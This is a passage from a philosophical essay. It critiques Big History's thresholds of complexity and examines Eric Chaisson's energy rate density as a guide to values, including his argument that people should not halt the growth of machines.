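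Spier also argues that the list gives far too much space to people. He dates human history from seven million years ago, so it covers about 0.05 percent of the time since the Big Bang, and writes that it contains four of the eight thresholds. By his own list it contains three (humans, agriculture and the modern world), or four if the proposed ninth is included.

Three out of eight thresholds is still a lot for 0.05 percent of the time. The crowding towards the present may simply reflect what people know and care about, as with the lists of milestones that Korotayev used.

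A related objection concerns where the thresholds apply. The first three apply throughout the universe, the fourth to one planetary system and the rest to one planet. Many other planetary systems formed before ours, and nobody knows whether life, or some other kind of complexity we cannot yet imagine, appeared elsewhere first. Spier accepts that any account has to narrow to the Earth at some point, because we know so little about what exists on other planets. He does the same in his own book, but tells readers so. Christian tells students that the story is about them, which partly answers the objection. Still, "thresholds of increasing complexity" sounds like a description of the whole universe.

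Spier's last main objection, and the one that matters most for questions of value, is that the thresholds record only increases in complexity, although stars burn out, species go extinct and societies lose knowledge. He proposed in 2010 that big historians should study "collective forgetting" alongside collective learning. OER Project's *Thresholds of Increasing Complexity*, a page of teaching resources, describes thresholds as moments when "everything changes forever", which makes the gains sound permanent. Chaisson's graph also leaves out declines.

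Big History's list of thresholds can hide losses of complexity. Agriculture, the seventh threshold, made human societies more complex by allowing people to build cities and states. But farmers also replaced varied forests and grasslands with fields of a few crops. Spier points out that human action has made the living world simpler over the past 12,000 years, roughly the whole history of farming.

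As Bain explains, Walter Alvarez divides Big History into four "regimes" (the cosmos, the Earth, life and humanity) instead of thresholds. Alvarez, the geologist who helped discover that an asteroid or comet had wiped out the dinosaurs, gives chance events a large role and argues that humans exist only because the dinosaurs died out. That extinction, which destroyed a great deal of complexity, is thus essential to his account but is not one of Christian's eight thresholds.

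When Spier objected to the thresholds in private, their defenders usually conceded that the choice was arbitrary but said that it worked well in teaching. Christian similarly tells students that the course could have covered many more thresholds, and Henriques and Volk describe them as "mostly educational anchor points". Spier asks why an arbitrary scheme should be so central. He recalls that supporters began to speak of "Threshold Five" without saying that they meant the origin of life, and that this habit divided the field into insiders and outsiders.

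The defense is reasonable for teaching. Historians know that the Middle Ages had no sharp beginning, but they still find the label useful. OER Project has also become less insistent on thresholds. It now presents them as "one way" of understanding historical development, and one of its activities has students test whether a list of mini thresholds of life is the right one. But if teachers chose the thresholds because they make a good course, the list cannot also be evidence that complexity rises in steps or that the universe was heading towards us.

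Spier, who has his own book to defend, says that his approach works considerably better. It describes many of the same changes but does not number them, and it gives more attention to decline. He also complains that Christian's TED talk and later work, including the school course, left out Chaisson's explanation of complexity in terms of energy flow, although the 2014 textbook does use Chaisson's ranking.

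### A creation story in secular form

Other critics worry more about the kind of story Big History tells than about its list of thresholds. Hesketh (2023), in *A History of Big History*, calls the approach "seemingly novel" and compares it with earlier attempts to join human and natural history, including universal histories and the "evolutionary epic", which presents evolution as one grand story leading up to humanity.

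In *Old Myths, New Bottles*, Lisa Sideris (2023), a professor of environmental studies, argues that Big History repeats the plot of the religious stories it is supposed to replace. In her reading, people begin in a fallen state, but their fault is fragmented knowledge rather than sin. They are saved by recovering a lost unity and end up with godlike power over the planet.

Sideris also objects that Christian simply assumes knowledge will turn into wisdom. In Christian's account, humans came to dominate the Earth through their unusual ability to learn together and to invent, and he expects the same abilities to rescue them from the damage they have done. Sideris argues that Christian describes a change in what people know, when they may need to change what they care about.

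This criticism applies to the ninth lesson. Christian is hopeful mainly because people learn and collaborate well, but they also needed both abilities to build nuclear weapons. He acknowledges that people have used knowledge to harm one another and asks whether they will have enough wisdom, but he does not explain where that wisdom will come from. To fill this gap, a teacher would have to discuss ethics or politics, such as how to weigh the interests of people not yet born.

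The comparison with religion is less damaging, because Christian openly accepts much of it. He calls Big History an "origin story" and says it serves some of the same purposes as older ones. He argues that people without such a story they can believe may suffer from what the sociologist Émile Durkheim called anomie, a sense of having no place in the world. Christian suggests that the common idea that modern science leaves the world without meaning "may be completely wrong", because a new story that works for all humans is still being developed.

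Defenders say Big History differs from older creation stories in two ways. Bain tells students that Big History's story does not belong to one region or culture, and that it relies on the best evidence available. Christian adds that the story has to change when the evidence does. In the forum where Sideris published her criticism, he also warned against "simple dichotomies" between modern science and traditional ways of seeing the world.

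Georg Gangl, who reviewed Hesketh's book for the journal *Metascience*, suggests that Big History might be a popular account of what the historical sciences have discovered, "true enough" for that purpose, rather than an ambitious research program or a creation myth presented as science. This description fits the school course well. A popular account can have a familiar plot and still get its facts right, and readers can check those facts one at a time. The plot needs separate scrutiny, because fossils and astronomical observations can't show that the story is heading towards a happy ending.

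### Katayama's cosmic humanism

Hirofumi Katayama, of J. F. Oberlin University in Tokyo, openly tries to draw values from Big History. In *Cosmic Humanism* (2023), he looks for a humanism that respects human dignity without putting people at the center of everything. He starts by criticizing two earlier versions.

The psychologist Steven Pinker bases his humanism on human flourishing and people's natural capacity for sympathy. He keeps facts and values apart, and says humanism supplies "the ought that supplements the is". Katayama admires this but thinks Pinker is too hostile to religion and too optimistic about economic growth on a finite planet.

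The biologist Julian Huxley, the first director of UNESCO, came much closer to Big History. He saw the universe as passing through physical, biological and cultural stages, and believed that evolution showed real progress. From this he concluded that humans had a duty to steer evolution. He urged people to conserve nature, but he also supported eugenics, including measures to stop the spread of genes he considered undesirable.

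According to Katayama, Huxley defended eugenics partly by arguing that culture changes thousands of times faster than biology, so deliberate selection could work far faster than natural selection. But speed does not justify a method of selection such as government sterilization. Huxley's case shows how someone with humane aims can treat a historical trend as a guide to what people should do.

Katayama draws a different lesson from the same history. He accepts that complexity matters but denies that it is among the most important values, because emphasizing it "brings hierarchy and order into the world of existence". People tend to put themselves at the top of such a hierarchy. He starts from what everything has in common. Each person has a social identity, but also a biological one shared with all living things and a cosmic one shared with all matter, since stars made most of the elements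 in our bodies. Katayama hopes that awareness of these deeper identities will help people live with one another and with other species. He calls this "originism" and contrasts it with futurism, because he looks for guidance in our origins rather than in where rising complexity might lead.

His main example is Tetsu Nakamura, a Japanese doctor who treated leprosy patients in Pakistan and later worked on irrigation in drought-stricken Afghanistan. Nakamura, a Christian working in a Muslim society, looked for what people had in common instead of criticizing their customs. The example is inspiring, but Nakamura appealed to a shared humanity, and he did not need a history of the universe to do that.

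Katayama's approach avoids ranking jets above people, but it also needs the bridge premise that a shared origin gives us a reason to care. That is plausible within a family, although even there people usually care because of the life they have shared. It is much harder to accept for all matter, because we share an origin in the stars with children, forests, gravel and the smallpox virus. Almost nobody regrets that vaccination eradicated smallpox. To explain why a child matters more than a virus, Katayama would need to appeal to a difference between them, such as the ability to feel or to have a life that can go well or badly.

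## Chaisson's step from the rising curve to advice about machines

Chaisson calls himself a "confirmed empiricist" and distrusts forecasts, but in two papers he moves from the history of energy rate density (Φm) to advice. One is a 2012 chapter for a book on the technological singularity, a predicted point at which machines overtake human intelligence and perhaps escape human control. The other, from 2014, applies cosmic evolution to climate, machines, economics and cancer. In both, he asks whether people should halt the growth of machines.

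Chaisson had not examined the singularity closely before he was asked to write the chapter, though a newspaper column had linked him with it ten years earlier. In that Boston Globe column, reprinted by Science Musings (2002), Chet Raymo discussed Chaisson's *Cosmic Evolution* alongside a book by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects computers to surpass people soon. Chaisson's book ranks a Pentium chip above the human brain, and Raymo took this to mean that people were giving up their place as the most complex things in the universe.

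### What he denies and what he concludes

Chaisson sees no purpose in the growth of complexity and no obvious progress, by which he means movement toward a goal. He admits he cannot prove this and calls his statements "squishy opinions". He also says his data are not reliable enough to show whether machines will dominate people, merge with them or merely help them. Modis found this too cautious and would have welcomed "at least an educated guess".

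Yet Chaisson does make a prediction in the chapter, writing that it seems "inevitable, indeed quite ordinary" that new forms of complexity will supplant humanity as the most complex system known, just as people took precedence over plants and reptiles. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a system can lose first place in complexity without disappearing, and plants did not disappear when people overtook them. If Φm measures complexity, humanity lost first place to aircraft decades ago. Whether machines will ever take control is a separate question, and Chaisson thinks people and machines might coexist, as plants and animals do.

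He then asks whether people should try to preserve their "essential humanity" and halt the growth of machines. He answers that "we should not and could not", given the natural rise of his curves.

Chaisson is more guarded in the 2014 paper than he was in 2012. In 2012 he asked the question himself and gave the answer as his own opinion ("to my mind"). In 2014 he attributes the question to "some people", just after mentioning leaders who want ethical limits and regulation for new technology, and answers that "it would seem that we should not, indeed could not". He now says that new forms of complexity will only "perhaps eventually" supplant humanity, and that they may supplant its tools too. His reason is still the natural rise of the curves. *Future Evolution* (Chaisson, 2013), a technical supplement to his website on cosmic evolution, uses the same guarded wording.

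### The argument in steps

Chaisson gives his reason in a single clause, so a reader has to supply the missing steps. The most natural way to do so is:

1. The rise in complexity is natural.
2. Machines continue that rise.
3. People cannot stop it.
4. People should not resist what is natural or unstoppable.
5. So people should not try to halt the growth of machines.

The first premise is true if "natural" means "part of nature", since Chaisson counts people and everything they make as part of nature. But in that sense a law against building certain machines would also be natural, because people would make that too. If "natural" instead means "what happens without human intervention", neither the machines nor the law would be natural. Chaisson himself writes that nature could not have built the machines without "sentient, technological beings".

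The second premise is true of some machines, but not of most of those that worry people. The highest point on Chaisson's graph of machines is a fighter aircraft. A government could stop all work on artificial intelligence without affecting that point, and grounding every fighter would not make computers less capable. Since Chaisson does not claim that Φm measures intelligence, the curve is poor evidence about machines that might outwit people.

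Chaisson's own account also undermines the third premise. He says that evolution is not a predictive science, that growth in Φm often levels off, and that it already seems to be doing so for engines and aircraft. The curve might rise again, but its past rise doesn't show that nobody can stop it. People have abandoned or cut back some powerful machines. Airlines stopped flying supersonic passenger jets in 2003, and the number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today.

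There are better reasons to think that halting machines would be difficult. A company or country that holds back may lose out to a rival that does not, and software is easy to copy. But these reasons concern incentives and enforcement, which people can alter through treaties, laws and inspections. They don't depend on whether Φm has risen since the Big Bang.

The third premise is also vague about time. Even if something more complex than humanity is bound to appear somewhere eventually, it might do so in ten million years or on another planet. People would still have to decide which machines to build this century.

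### Why inevitability gives no reason

The fourth premise is the bridge premise, which connects the argument's facts to its advice. One part concerns what is unstoppable and the other what is natural.

Suppose first that people could not halt machines. Then "should not" adds nothing to "could not", because they have no choice to make. Many philosophers accept the principle, usually credited to Immanuel Kant, that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. By this principle, people would have no duty to halt machines. It would not follow that they have a duty to let machines grow, or that the result would be good. A patient's death may be a loss even though the doctor has no duty to make the patient immortal.

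If people could halt the growth of machines, that growth is not inevitable, and inevitability cannot be a reason to allow it. They would have to compare what they would gain and lose by halting it, and the curve does not help them make that comparison.

A more sensible version of the premise is that people should not waste effort on a hopeless cause, such as trying to stop the Sun from growing brighter. But people can often delay or shape something they cannot prevent. Medicine is worth paying for even though everyone eventually dies. Even if very complex machines are certain to arrive, people could try to delay them, make them safer or keep control of them.

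The other part of the premise, that people should not resist what is natural, is even weaker. Most species that ever lived are extinct, and Chaisson describes extinction as the normal fate of complex systems, but few people take this as a reason to welcome human extinction. Asteroid impacts are natural too, and for most of history people could do nothing about them. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, as practice for preventing an impact on Earth.

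Chaisson does not apply the premise consistently either. The table compares how his 2014 paper treats four processes he regards as natural or as consequences of physical law.

| Process | His description | His advice |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of tumors | A kind of evolution among cells | Look for a cure |
| Heat from energy use | A result of the laws of thermodynamics | Switch to solar power |
| Collapse of cities | A frequent outcome for complex systems | Secure more energy |
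| Growth of machines | Part of a natural rise | Do not halt it |

Chaisson suggests treating cancer by giving tumors slightly more energy, which would raise their Φm toward that of healthy cells. The idea is speculative, and he accepts that the tumors might simply grow faster, but he clearly thinks people should fight the disease. Detroit, which he called a "naturally collapsing city", is a similar case. Its residents did not take this as a reason to let it collapse, and in 2023 its population grew for the first time since 1957. He advises people to intervene in the first three cases because the outcome would otherwise be bad for them. To advise against intervening in the fourth, he would need to show that halting the growth of machines would be worse for people than letting it continue.

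### Health, education and welfare

Chaisson comes close to giving such a reason in the next paragraph of the 2012 chapter. He writes that growing complexity has clearly improved people's health, schooling and welfare, but has also greatly increased their demand for energy. The 2014 paper adds that energy has reduced drudgery, cooked food, lit homes and powered transport. Read charitably, he means that machines have done people a great deal of good and that halting them would mean losing further benefits.

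This argument is much better. Its bridge premise is that people should promote what improves human lives, which almost everyone accepts, at least when nobody else is harmed. The factual part is also largely true, since people with no electricity or clean fuel usually gain a lot when they get them.

But the argument depends on human welfare rather than on Φm, and a higher Φm does not always mean greater welfare. Extra energy does the most good where people have very little of it. Americans use about twice as much energy per person as the Japanese and live about five years less. Chaisson's method would give American society the higher Φm, but it would not clearly be better off by his own tests of health and welfare.

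An argument from welfare would count in favor of halting a new machine that made people poorer, sicker or less safe. It also cannot justify replacing humanity, because no human lives would be left to improve. The charitable reading therefore supports building many machines, but not a general rule against stopping them.

### The heat limit

Chaisson argues that society could overheat the Earth even if it stopped emitting greenhouse gases, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Fossil fuels, nuclear power and geothermal power release energy that would otherwise stay stored or emerge much more slowly. This heat now warms the planet by less than 0.1°C, but the warming increases with energy use.

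His calculation uses the rule that the power a warm body radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. The Earth's surface averages about 288 kelvin (15°C), and the planet absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight:

- **Extra power for 3°C of warming:** (291 ÷ 288)⁴ ≈ 1.04, so the Earth must give off about 4 percent more
- **In terawatts:** 4 percent of 120,000 ≈ 4,800
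- **Compared with present use:** 4,800 ÷ 19 ≈ 250, or about eight doublings
- **Time at 2 percent growth a year:** each doubling takes about 35 years, and 8 × 35 = 280 years

At the same rate of growth, warming would reach 10°C after about 350 years. Chaisson also works through a case he considers more realistic, in which population levels off at 9 billion and poorer countries catch up with richer ones before growth slows to 1 percent. In that case, the Earth warms by 3°C in about 320 years. He adds that clouds and greenhouse gases could amplify the effect, so less energy would be needed to produce the same warming. He says his times are therefore probably lower limits, but this is a slip, since amplification would make the warming come sooner.

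In 1979 Chaisson had already listed the heating of the Earth by fuel use among the natural limits that no future technology could overcome.

The physics is sound, but the date depends almost entirely on the assumed growth in energy use. If use grows at a steady 1 percent a year, the same calculation gives about 560 years. With no growth, today's 19 terawatts would keep the Earth only about 0.01°C warmer, however long people used them. Greenhouse gases have already warmed it by more than 1°C, so they are a far more urgent problem.

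In this case Chaisson sees that a rising curve leads to disaster and recommends a change of course. He does not say that people should accept the heat because their energy use has risen naturally for 300,000 years. If they can redirect the world's energy supply, they can presumably also do something about the growth of machines, which run on that supply.

### More energy from the Sun

Chaisson's solution is solar power, along with wind, water and waves, which also get nearly all their energy from the Sun. Sunlight warms the Earth whether or not people use it first, so a solar panel adds little heat. Collecting sunlight in space and beaming it down would not help, because that light would otherwise have missed the Earth. Chaisson calculates that the Earth receives about as much solar energy in an hour as humanity uses in a year, and concludes that this is enough to power economic growth "practically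 forever".

That is too optimistic if growth means growth in energy use. At 2 percent growth a year, people would need all 120,000 terawatts of sunlight the Earth absorbs after about 440 years. Waste heat would cause 3°C of warming after 280 years, so solar power would gain them at most about 160 years.

Problems would start well before then. Chaisson gives the efficiency of solar cells as just under 20 percent, so cells producing 4,800 terawatts would have to catch at least 24,000 terawatts of sunlight, a fifth of all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Dark panels also absorb light that pale ground would have reflected, and on that scale they would warm the planet noticeably. Switching to solar power is still good advice, because it replaces fuels that emit greenhouse gases, but only a limit on energy use can solve the problem Chaisson describes.

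He does not want such a limit. He writes that rising energy use per person "might well be a cultural imperative if the human species is to survive". He expects people to need more energy for air conditioning, for moving cities away from rising seas and for capturing greenhouse gases. He also doubts that efficiency will reduce demand, because people who buy economical cars often drive them more, which economists call the rebound effect. He cites two articles for this effect, but one of them, by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues, is titled "The Rebound Effect Is Overplayed".

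In *Energy Budgets of Evolving Nations and Their Growing Cities*, Chaisson (2022) takes the same position, saying that evolution has no "directionality" but also that humanity must use more energy, from the Sun, to survive. He suggests that developed nations whose energy use per person is nearly flat should last, while those whose use is falling "seem likely to fail". Britain is an awkward case for this view. Its energy use per person has fallen by more than a third since 2000, partly because it imports more of the goods it once made, but its economy has grown and its people live longer. Energy use can fall because people insulate their houses as well as because a country is collapsing.

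### What follows from wanting to survive

The condition "if the human species is to survive" makes Chaisson's advice what Kant called a hypothetical imperative, which tells people what to do if they have a certain goal. "Take an umbrella if you want to stay dry" is an example. Chaisson's advice doesn't require complexity to be good, and almost everyone already has the goal of survival. Its weak point is whether each thing he recommends would help people survive.

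Avoiding several degrees of warming from waste heat easily passes this test. Solar power also passes, mainly because it emits less greenhouse gas. Waste heat alone is a weaker reason to adopt it, since people could also avoid that warming by holding their energy use near its present level.

Human survival does not require ever-rising energy use per person. By Chaisson's figures, hunter-gatherers used about 200 watts each, compared with 2,600 for the average person today, and humans survived that way for most of their history. Eight billion people could not live as hunter-gatherers, and the poorest need more energy than they have, but this shows only that people need enough energy. Chaisson also holds that too much energy destroys a system, so survival should sometimes require using less.

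Chaisson's advice about machines has the weakest support. Whether halting them would help people survive depends on how dangerous they are, and he says he cannot determine that from his data. The goal of human survival would be a reason to halt any machines that threatened it, but also a reason to build machines that protected people from disease or famine. His "should not" requires a judgment about the risks, and he never makes one.

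### His earlier case for steering evolution

Chaisson had earlier written at length about ethics and given people a much more active role. His book *The Life Era* (1987) describes a new age in which living things begin to control matter through technology, much as matter came to dominate radiation in the early universe. Publishers Weekly's review described his view as one in which humans "give creative direction to evolution". According to Kirkus Reviews, he thought people could now decide "for better or for worse", and called for a universal system of ethics to help them choose the better.

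In his 1988 essay *Our Cosmic Heritage*, Chaisson calls cosmic evolution his religion and the process of change his God. He writes that people can "change that change" in ways that lead to beneficial evolution rather than extinction. He wants a global ethics suited to "the preservation of all humankind" and does not expect philosophy, religion or science alone to supply it. He also criticizes scientists, himself included, for ignoring the social effects of their work until late in their careers.

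He supports this with a principle he calls cosmic selection, under which only technological civilizations that adopt a global ethics in time survive. There is no evidence for this principle, since nobody has observed any technological civilization besides our own. Survival is also a poor test of ethics, because a stable tyranny might outlast a fair society. Still, in the essay's main argument, as in the better parts of his later advice, he takes human survival as the goal and considers what people must do to reach it.

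In the 2013 supplement, Chaisson tries to connect the Life Era with his numbers by saying that it begins when Φm rises above the energy density of matter. But Φm has units of energy per second per gram, while an energy density has units of energy per volume, so neither can be larger than the other, just as a speed cannot be larger than a weight. He accepts that the units differ and calls the comparison "only aesthetic". He also writes that people are now "forcing a change in the way things change" and, eleven pages later, that they could not halt the growth of machines.

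Chaisson (1999), in *Ethical Evolution*, rejects the second of these ideas almost directly. He writes that humankind is "not a mere passenger on the arrow of time" and has at least some freedom to shape its fate. He adds that people certainly make progress, though the universe may not. Even the 2014 paper returns to this view at the end, where Chaisson writes that "the choice is probably ours" whether civilization endures. If so, people can also choose what to do about machines, and they need a better reason for their choice than the rising curve.

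## Energy rate density as a standard of value: rules and test cases

The rising curve would be a good reason to build more powerful machines if a higher energy rate density (Φm) were better in itself. Chaisson does not claim that higher is better, but people who treat a high place in his ranking as a mark of worth assume some version of this, and the idea is precise enough to test.

The simplest version of the standard is the bridge premise from the jet and brain example, that whatever has the higher Φm is worth more. This premise alone can't settle a choice between one jet and a thousand brains, which also requires a rule for combining the values of many things into the value of a whole outcome.

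### Five ways to combine the values

In the table, Pᵢ is the power flowing through a thing and mᵢ is its mass, so its Φm is Pᵢ / mᵢ. Σ means the sum over all the things that count.

| Rule | Value of an outcome | Easiest way to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Total over mass | Σ mᵢ × (Pᵢ / mᵢ) = Σ Pᵢ | Release more power |
| Total over things | Σ (Pᵢ / mᵢ) | Divide things into more parts |
| Average | Σ Pᵢ / Σ mᵢ | Get rid of whatever is below average |
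| Peak | The largest Pᵢ / mᵢ | Run one extreme machine |
| Optimum | The number of things within the best range for their kind | Keep more things within their range |

The first rule counts every gram equally, so a thing's value is its Φm multiplied by its mass, which is its total power. The Sun's 4 × 10²⁶ watts then count about 20 trillion times as much as humanity's 2 × 10¹³. The Sun also brightens by about 1 percent every 100 million years. At that rate, about every four hours its output rises by as much power as all of humanity uses, which under this rule would be enough to make up for human extinction.

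The rule becomes stranger if it also sums power over time. Power multiplied by time is energy, so the total would depend only on how much energy flows. A log that burns in an hour would contribute about as much as an identical log that rots over 20 years and feeds beetles and fungi.

The second rule avoids this by giving each thing one score, whatever its mass. The total then depends on what counts as one thing. Chaisson points out that a single human cell has roughly the same Φm as the whole body, just as a piece broken off a rock has the same density as the whole rock. A person therefore contributes about 20,000 erg/s/g if counted as one thing, but about 10¹⁷ if counted as 10 trillion cells.

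### Stars and canyons

Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, describes a similar problem with adding up beauty. If a magnificent canyon has value even when nobody ever sees it, as some people think, then the universe probably contains trillions of valuable canyons on planets that nobody will visit. Their tiny values might add up to more than the value of all beings that can think or feel. Kahane finds this absurd and suggests two ways to avoid this conclusion. Either canyons have value only when someone contemplates them, or their value is of a lower order, so that no number of canyons could outweigh a thinking or feeling being.

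A defender of total power cannot use either solution, because a watt in the Sun and a watt in a brain count the same by that standard. To give the brain's watt priority, the defender would have to appeal to something special about brains, such as thought or feeling, which would then be the real standard of value.

The Sun has instrumental value because it keeps us alive, but this doesn't justify its score. An identical star with only barren planets would have the same power and keep nobody alive. Kahane argues that even an exploding star is insignificant, however far its effects reach, if it makes no difference to anything of value.

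Nick Hughes, interviewed for The Irish Times' *Does the scale of the universe make human life pointless?*, distinguishes causal significance from significance in terms of value. He accepts that any individual has a negligible causal effect on the universe as a whole, but thinks humanity may still matter in terms of value. Total power is at best a rough guide to causal significance.

Some philosophers think that cosmic scale bears on value. Elson (2025), in *The size of the universe against robust realism*, argues that the universe's size and emptiness should make us less confident that anything matters objectively. According to the summary in Daily Nous' *Does the Size of the Universe Matter to Whether Anything Objectively Matters?*, he reasons that our judgments about value are part of the evidence for objective values, and that they make up a smaller share of all the evidence in a larger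 universe. A reader objected that evidence need not grow with distance, and Elson agreed that this was a major point of dispute. Even if he is right, his argument is about objective value in general and gives no reason to rank a star above a person.

### Averages, peaks and best ranges

An average over all the matter in the universe is really the first rule again. The total mass hardly changes, so dividing by it makes no difference to which outcome comes out best. The average becomes a separate rule only if some matter doesn't count, for example if one averages over living things alone. Suppose that a group has total power P and total mass M, and that it loses a member with power p and mass m. Then

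(P − p) / (M − m) > P / M exactly when p / m < P / M

Losing any member with a below-average Φm raises the average. Most plants have a lower Φm than most animals, so clearing a forest would count as an improvement, at least until the animals living there starved. Critics of average utilitarianism, the view that we should aim for the highest average happiness, similarly object that killing unhappy people could raise the average.

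If only the highest Φm counts, a single F-35 in flight could set the total value, at 82 million erg/s/g by Chaisson's figures. A second one would add nothing, and losing every forest and city would not lower the total as long as the first jet kept flying, since a parked jet has a Φm of zero. The F-35 holds the record only if parts are not counted separately. The tungsten filament in a 60-watt light bulb weighs about 20 milligrams, so its Φm is about 30 billion erg/s/g, several hundred times the jet's.

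The fifth rule is closest to Chaisson's own thinking, since he holds that every kind of system has an optimum range of Φm. He writes that systems within this range can "survive, prosper, and evolve", while nature eliminates the rest. If the range is optimal because it helps systems survive, then survival is what has value, and the right Φm is only a means to it.

How long something lasts is a poor standard of value by itself. Chaisson describes seafloor microbes that live about 10,000 times more slowly than laboratory cultures, with a Φm of only about 100 erg/s/g, and a dead star can take around a trillion years to go dark. Few people would trade a human life for either. "Prosper" is a more promising standard, but if it means that a being's life goes well, then the standard is welfare, which has no fixed relation to energy per gram.

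What is optimal for one system can also be fatal to another. In Chaisson's view, tumors fall below the optimum range for healthy cells, but cells from the cancer that killed Henrietta Lacks in 1951 still multiply in laboratories around the world. By the standard of survival, the cancer did better than she did, so we have to talk about her life to explain why she mattered more.

### Two minds with the same thoughts

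Imagine two computers of equal mass that run the same mind, with the same thoughts, feelings and conversations. One has older chips and draws 200 watts, while the other draws 20. The one with older chips has ten times the Φm, so under the simplest rule it is worth ten times as much.

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, start from the premise that if two beings deserve different degrees of moral consideration, some relevant difference between them must explain why. They propose that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant, and that a being's underlying architecture matters only through its effect on these. The two computers have the same psychology, and we can suppose that they have the same friends, so they differ only in how much electricity they use.

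Bostrom (2001), in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, makes the related claim that it does not matter morally whether a mind runs on silicon or living tissue if this affects neither its functioning nor its consciousness. This principle is controversial, partly because some philosophers think that only living things can be conscious. But the example does not depend on it, since both computers contain the same materials. Someone who doubts that computers can have minds could instead imagine two people, one with a less efficient metabolism.

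The case is even clearer with one mind at two times. If an engineer replaces its old chips with efficient ones while it is thinking, the mind notices nothing and loses nothing, yet its value by this standard falls by nine-tenths. Bolting on a steel plate as heavy as the computer would halve the remaining value.

Extra power could matter if it affected the mind. For example, the 200-watt computer might run ten copies of the same mind, and some philosophers would say that ten copies have ten times as much experience as one. If so, the number of minds would explain the difference in value, and ten copies on chips that used less power would be worth just as much.

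### Birds, people and kilowatts

Birds are harder to judge by common sense, because people may well undervalue them. Chaisson cites laboratory measurements of 50 vertebrate species, which average about 9,000 erg/s/g for reptiles, 56,000 for mammals and 78,000 for birds. The figure for the human body is about 20,000, so by this standard an average bird would be worth about four people. A murre, a type of seabird, reaches about a million in flight and would be worth 50 people.

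Human vanity cannot explain every objection to the rule, though a defender might accept this result and blame our resistance to it on vanity. Chaisson himself suggests that birds' bodies may be more complex than ours, since they have to work in three dimensions, though he adds that this does not make birds smarter. But the rule also gives odd results when we compare an individual with itself at different times. A hovering hummingbird uses up to eight times as much energy as it does at rest, and a sleeping one uses about a third of the resting rate, so its worth could fall by a factor of about 24 between hovering and sleep. An overactive thyroid raises a person's metabolic rate, so curing the condition would make the patient worth less.

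The most troubling results come from comparing people. In his first 2011 paper, Chaisson puts average energy use at about 12 kilowatts per person in North America, 4.5 in Europe and 0.5 in Africa. Dividing by a 50-kilogram body, as he does for humanity as a whole, gives:

- **North America:** 12,000 W ÷ 50 kg = 240 W/kg, or 2.4 million erg/s/g
- **Africa:** 500 W ÷ 50 kg = 10 W/kg, or 100,000 erg/s/g

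If Φm measured worth, an average North American would be worth 24 Africans. A student who moved from Nairobi to Chicago and adopted local habits would gain most of that difference within weeks. An astronaut on the International Space Station, at about 10 million erg/s/g by Chaisson's estimate, would be worth 100 Africans while aboard. Chaisson uses these figures to describe societies and makes no such claim about people's worth. But these conclusions follow directly from applying the simplest rule to his numbers, which is a strong reason to reject the rule.

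Energy matters to these people because it affects how well they live. Moving one kilowatt from a person using 12 to a person using 0.5 would cut the first person's power by about 8 percent and triple the second's. Most people would expect the second person's life to improve far more than the first person's worsened. But total power would stay the same, so by the first rule in the table, nothing would have improved.

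### Judging kinds instead of individuals

Someone could defend Φm as a standard of value by assigning worth to kinds rather than individuals, just as Chaisson uses averages for broad classes. A sleeping hummingbird would then have the same worth as a hovering one, and a person in Nairobi the same worth as a person in Chicago.

This helps only if there is a reason to choose one kind over another. The student in Nairobi is a human being, a mammal and a member of a particular society. Chaisson's categories include hunter-gatherers, at about 40,000 erg/s/g, and "technologists" in developed countries, at about 2 million. If those are the relevant kinds, a hunter-gatherer alive today is worth a fiftieth of a technologist, and the problem of unequal consumption returns.

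A defender could instead judge each individual by the average Φm of its species, which would make all people equal. But the average bird and the average mouse would still rank above us. The rule would also need something like species for machines. If the two computers with the same mind were different standard models, one with ten times the Φm of the other, the rule would still rank one above the other.

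It is also unclear why an individual's worth should depend on the average of its kind. Some philosophers appeal to kinds, for example to explain why a newborn baby has full moral status before it can reason. They usually argue that humans are a rational kind of being, and they can say why reason matters. Others, such as James Rachels, reply that an individual's treatment should depend on its own characteristics. A defender of Φm has a more basic problem, because averaging a quantity over a group cannot give it a moral importance that it lacks in each member.

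### A sign of something valuable

Φm might still be useful as evidence of something else that has value, as a fever is evidence of infection. To show this, researchers need to recognize the valuable thing in some cases without relying on Φm, and find that it goes with a high Φm. They also need a reason to expect the link to hold in the new cases they want to judge.

There is good evidence linking the brain's energy use to consciousness within one narrow group, patients with severe brain injuries. In 2016 Johan Stender and colleagues reported in *Current Biology* on brain scans of 131 such patients. Those whose brains used less than about 42 percent of the normal amount of glucose, the brain's main fuel, were generally unconscious. The measurement correctly indicated whether a patient was aware, or would soon regain awareness, in 94 percent of cases. Doctors could check the results against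 the patients' behavior, and all the patients had the same kind of brain.

The threshold does not apply to other systems. By Chaisson's figure for the human brain, 42 percent of normal is about 63,000 erg/s/g. The brains of lizards and many insects are below that, at about 50,000, and a human heart is well above it, but this is no reason to conclude that lizards lack consciousness or that hearts have it. Even a person can be unconscious while their brain uses much more energy than usual, as happens during a generalized seizure.

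The evidence is weaker for intelligence. Chaisson suggests that the Φm of brains might be a better sign of it than their size relative to the body, if there were enough data, but his existing figures are not encouraging. From insects to whales, brains differ in mass by a factor of about a million, but nearly all have a Φm within a few times 100,000. The human brain's value is only about 1.5 times a mouse's. He puts the average for primates at about 200,000 and the human figure at 150,000, yet writes in the same paper that the human value is higher than any other living primate's. A resting brain uses at most about 10 percent less energy than a busy one, so we can tell very little from Φm about what a brain is thinking.

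Φm is a good sign of capability in engines, whose job is to deliver power, but not in computers, because their efficiency has changed so much. It would become even less reliable if people started trying to raise it. Anyone could raise a computer's Φm by installing a heater, without making the computer any more capable or conscious.

### A limit on what is possible

Energy per unit of mass does set real limits on anything that has to lift its own weight. To climb at speed v, a machine or animal of mass m needs useful power of at least mgv, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 meters per second squared. Dividing by mass gives

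P / m ≥ g × v

An aircraft that climbs at 10 meters per second therefore needs at least 98 watts of useful power per kilogram, or about 980,000 erg/s/g. A fit cyclist can sustain about 4 watts per kilogram, so can gain height at no more than about 0.4 meters per second. Engineers can apply this limit without holding any view about complexity.

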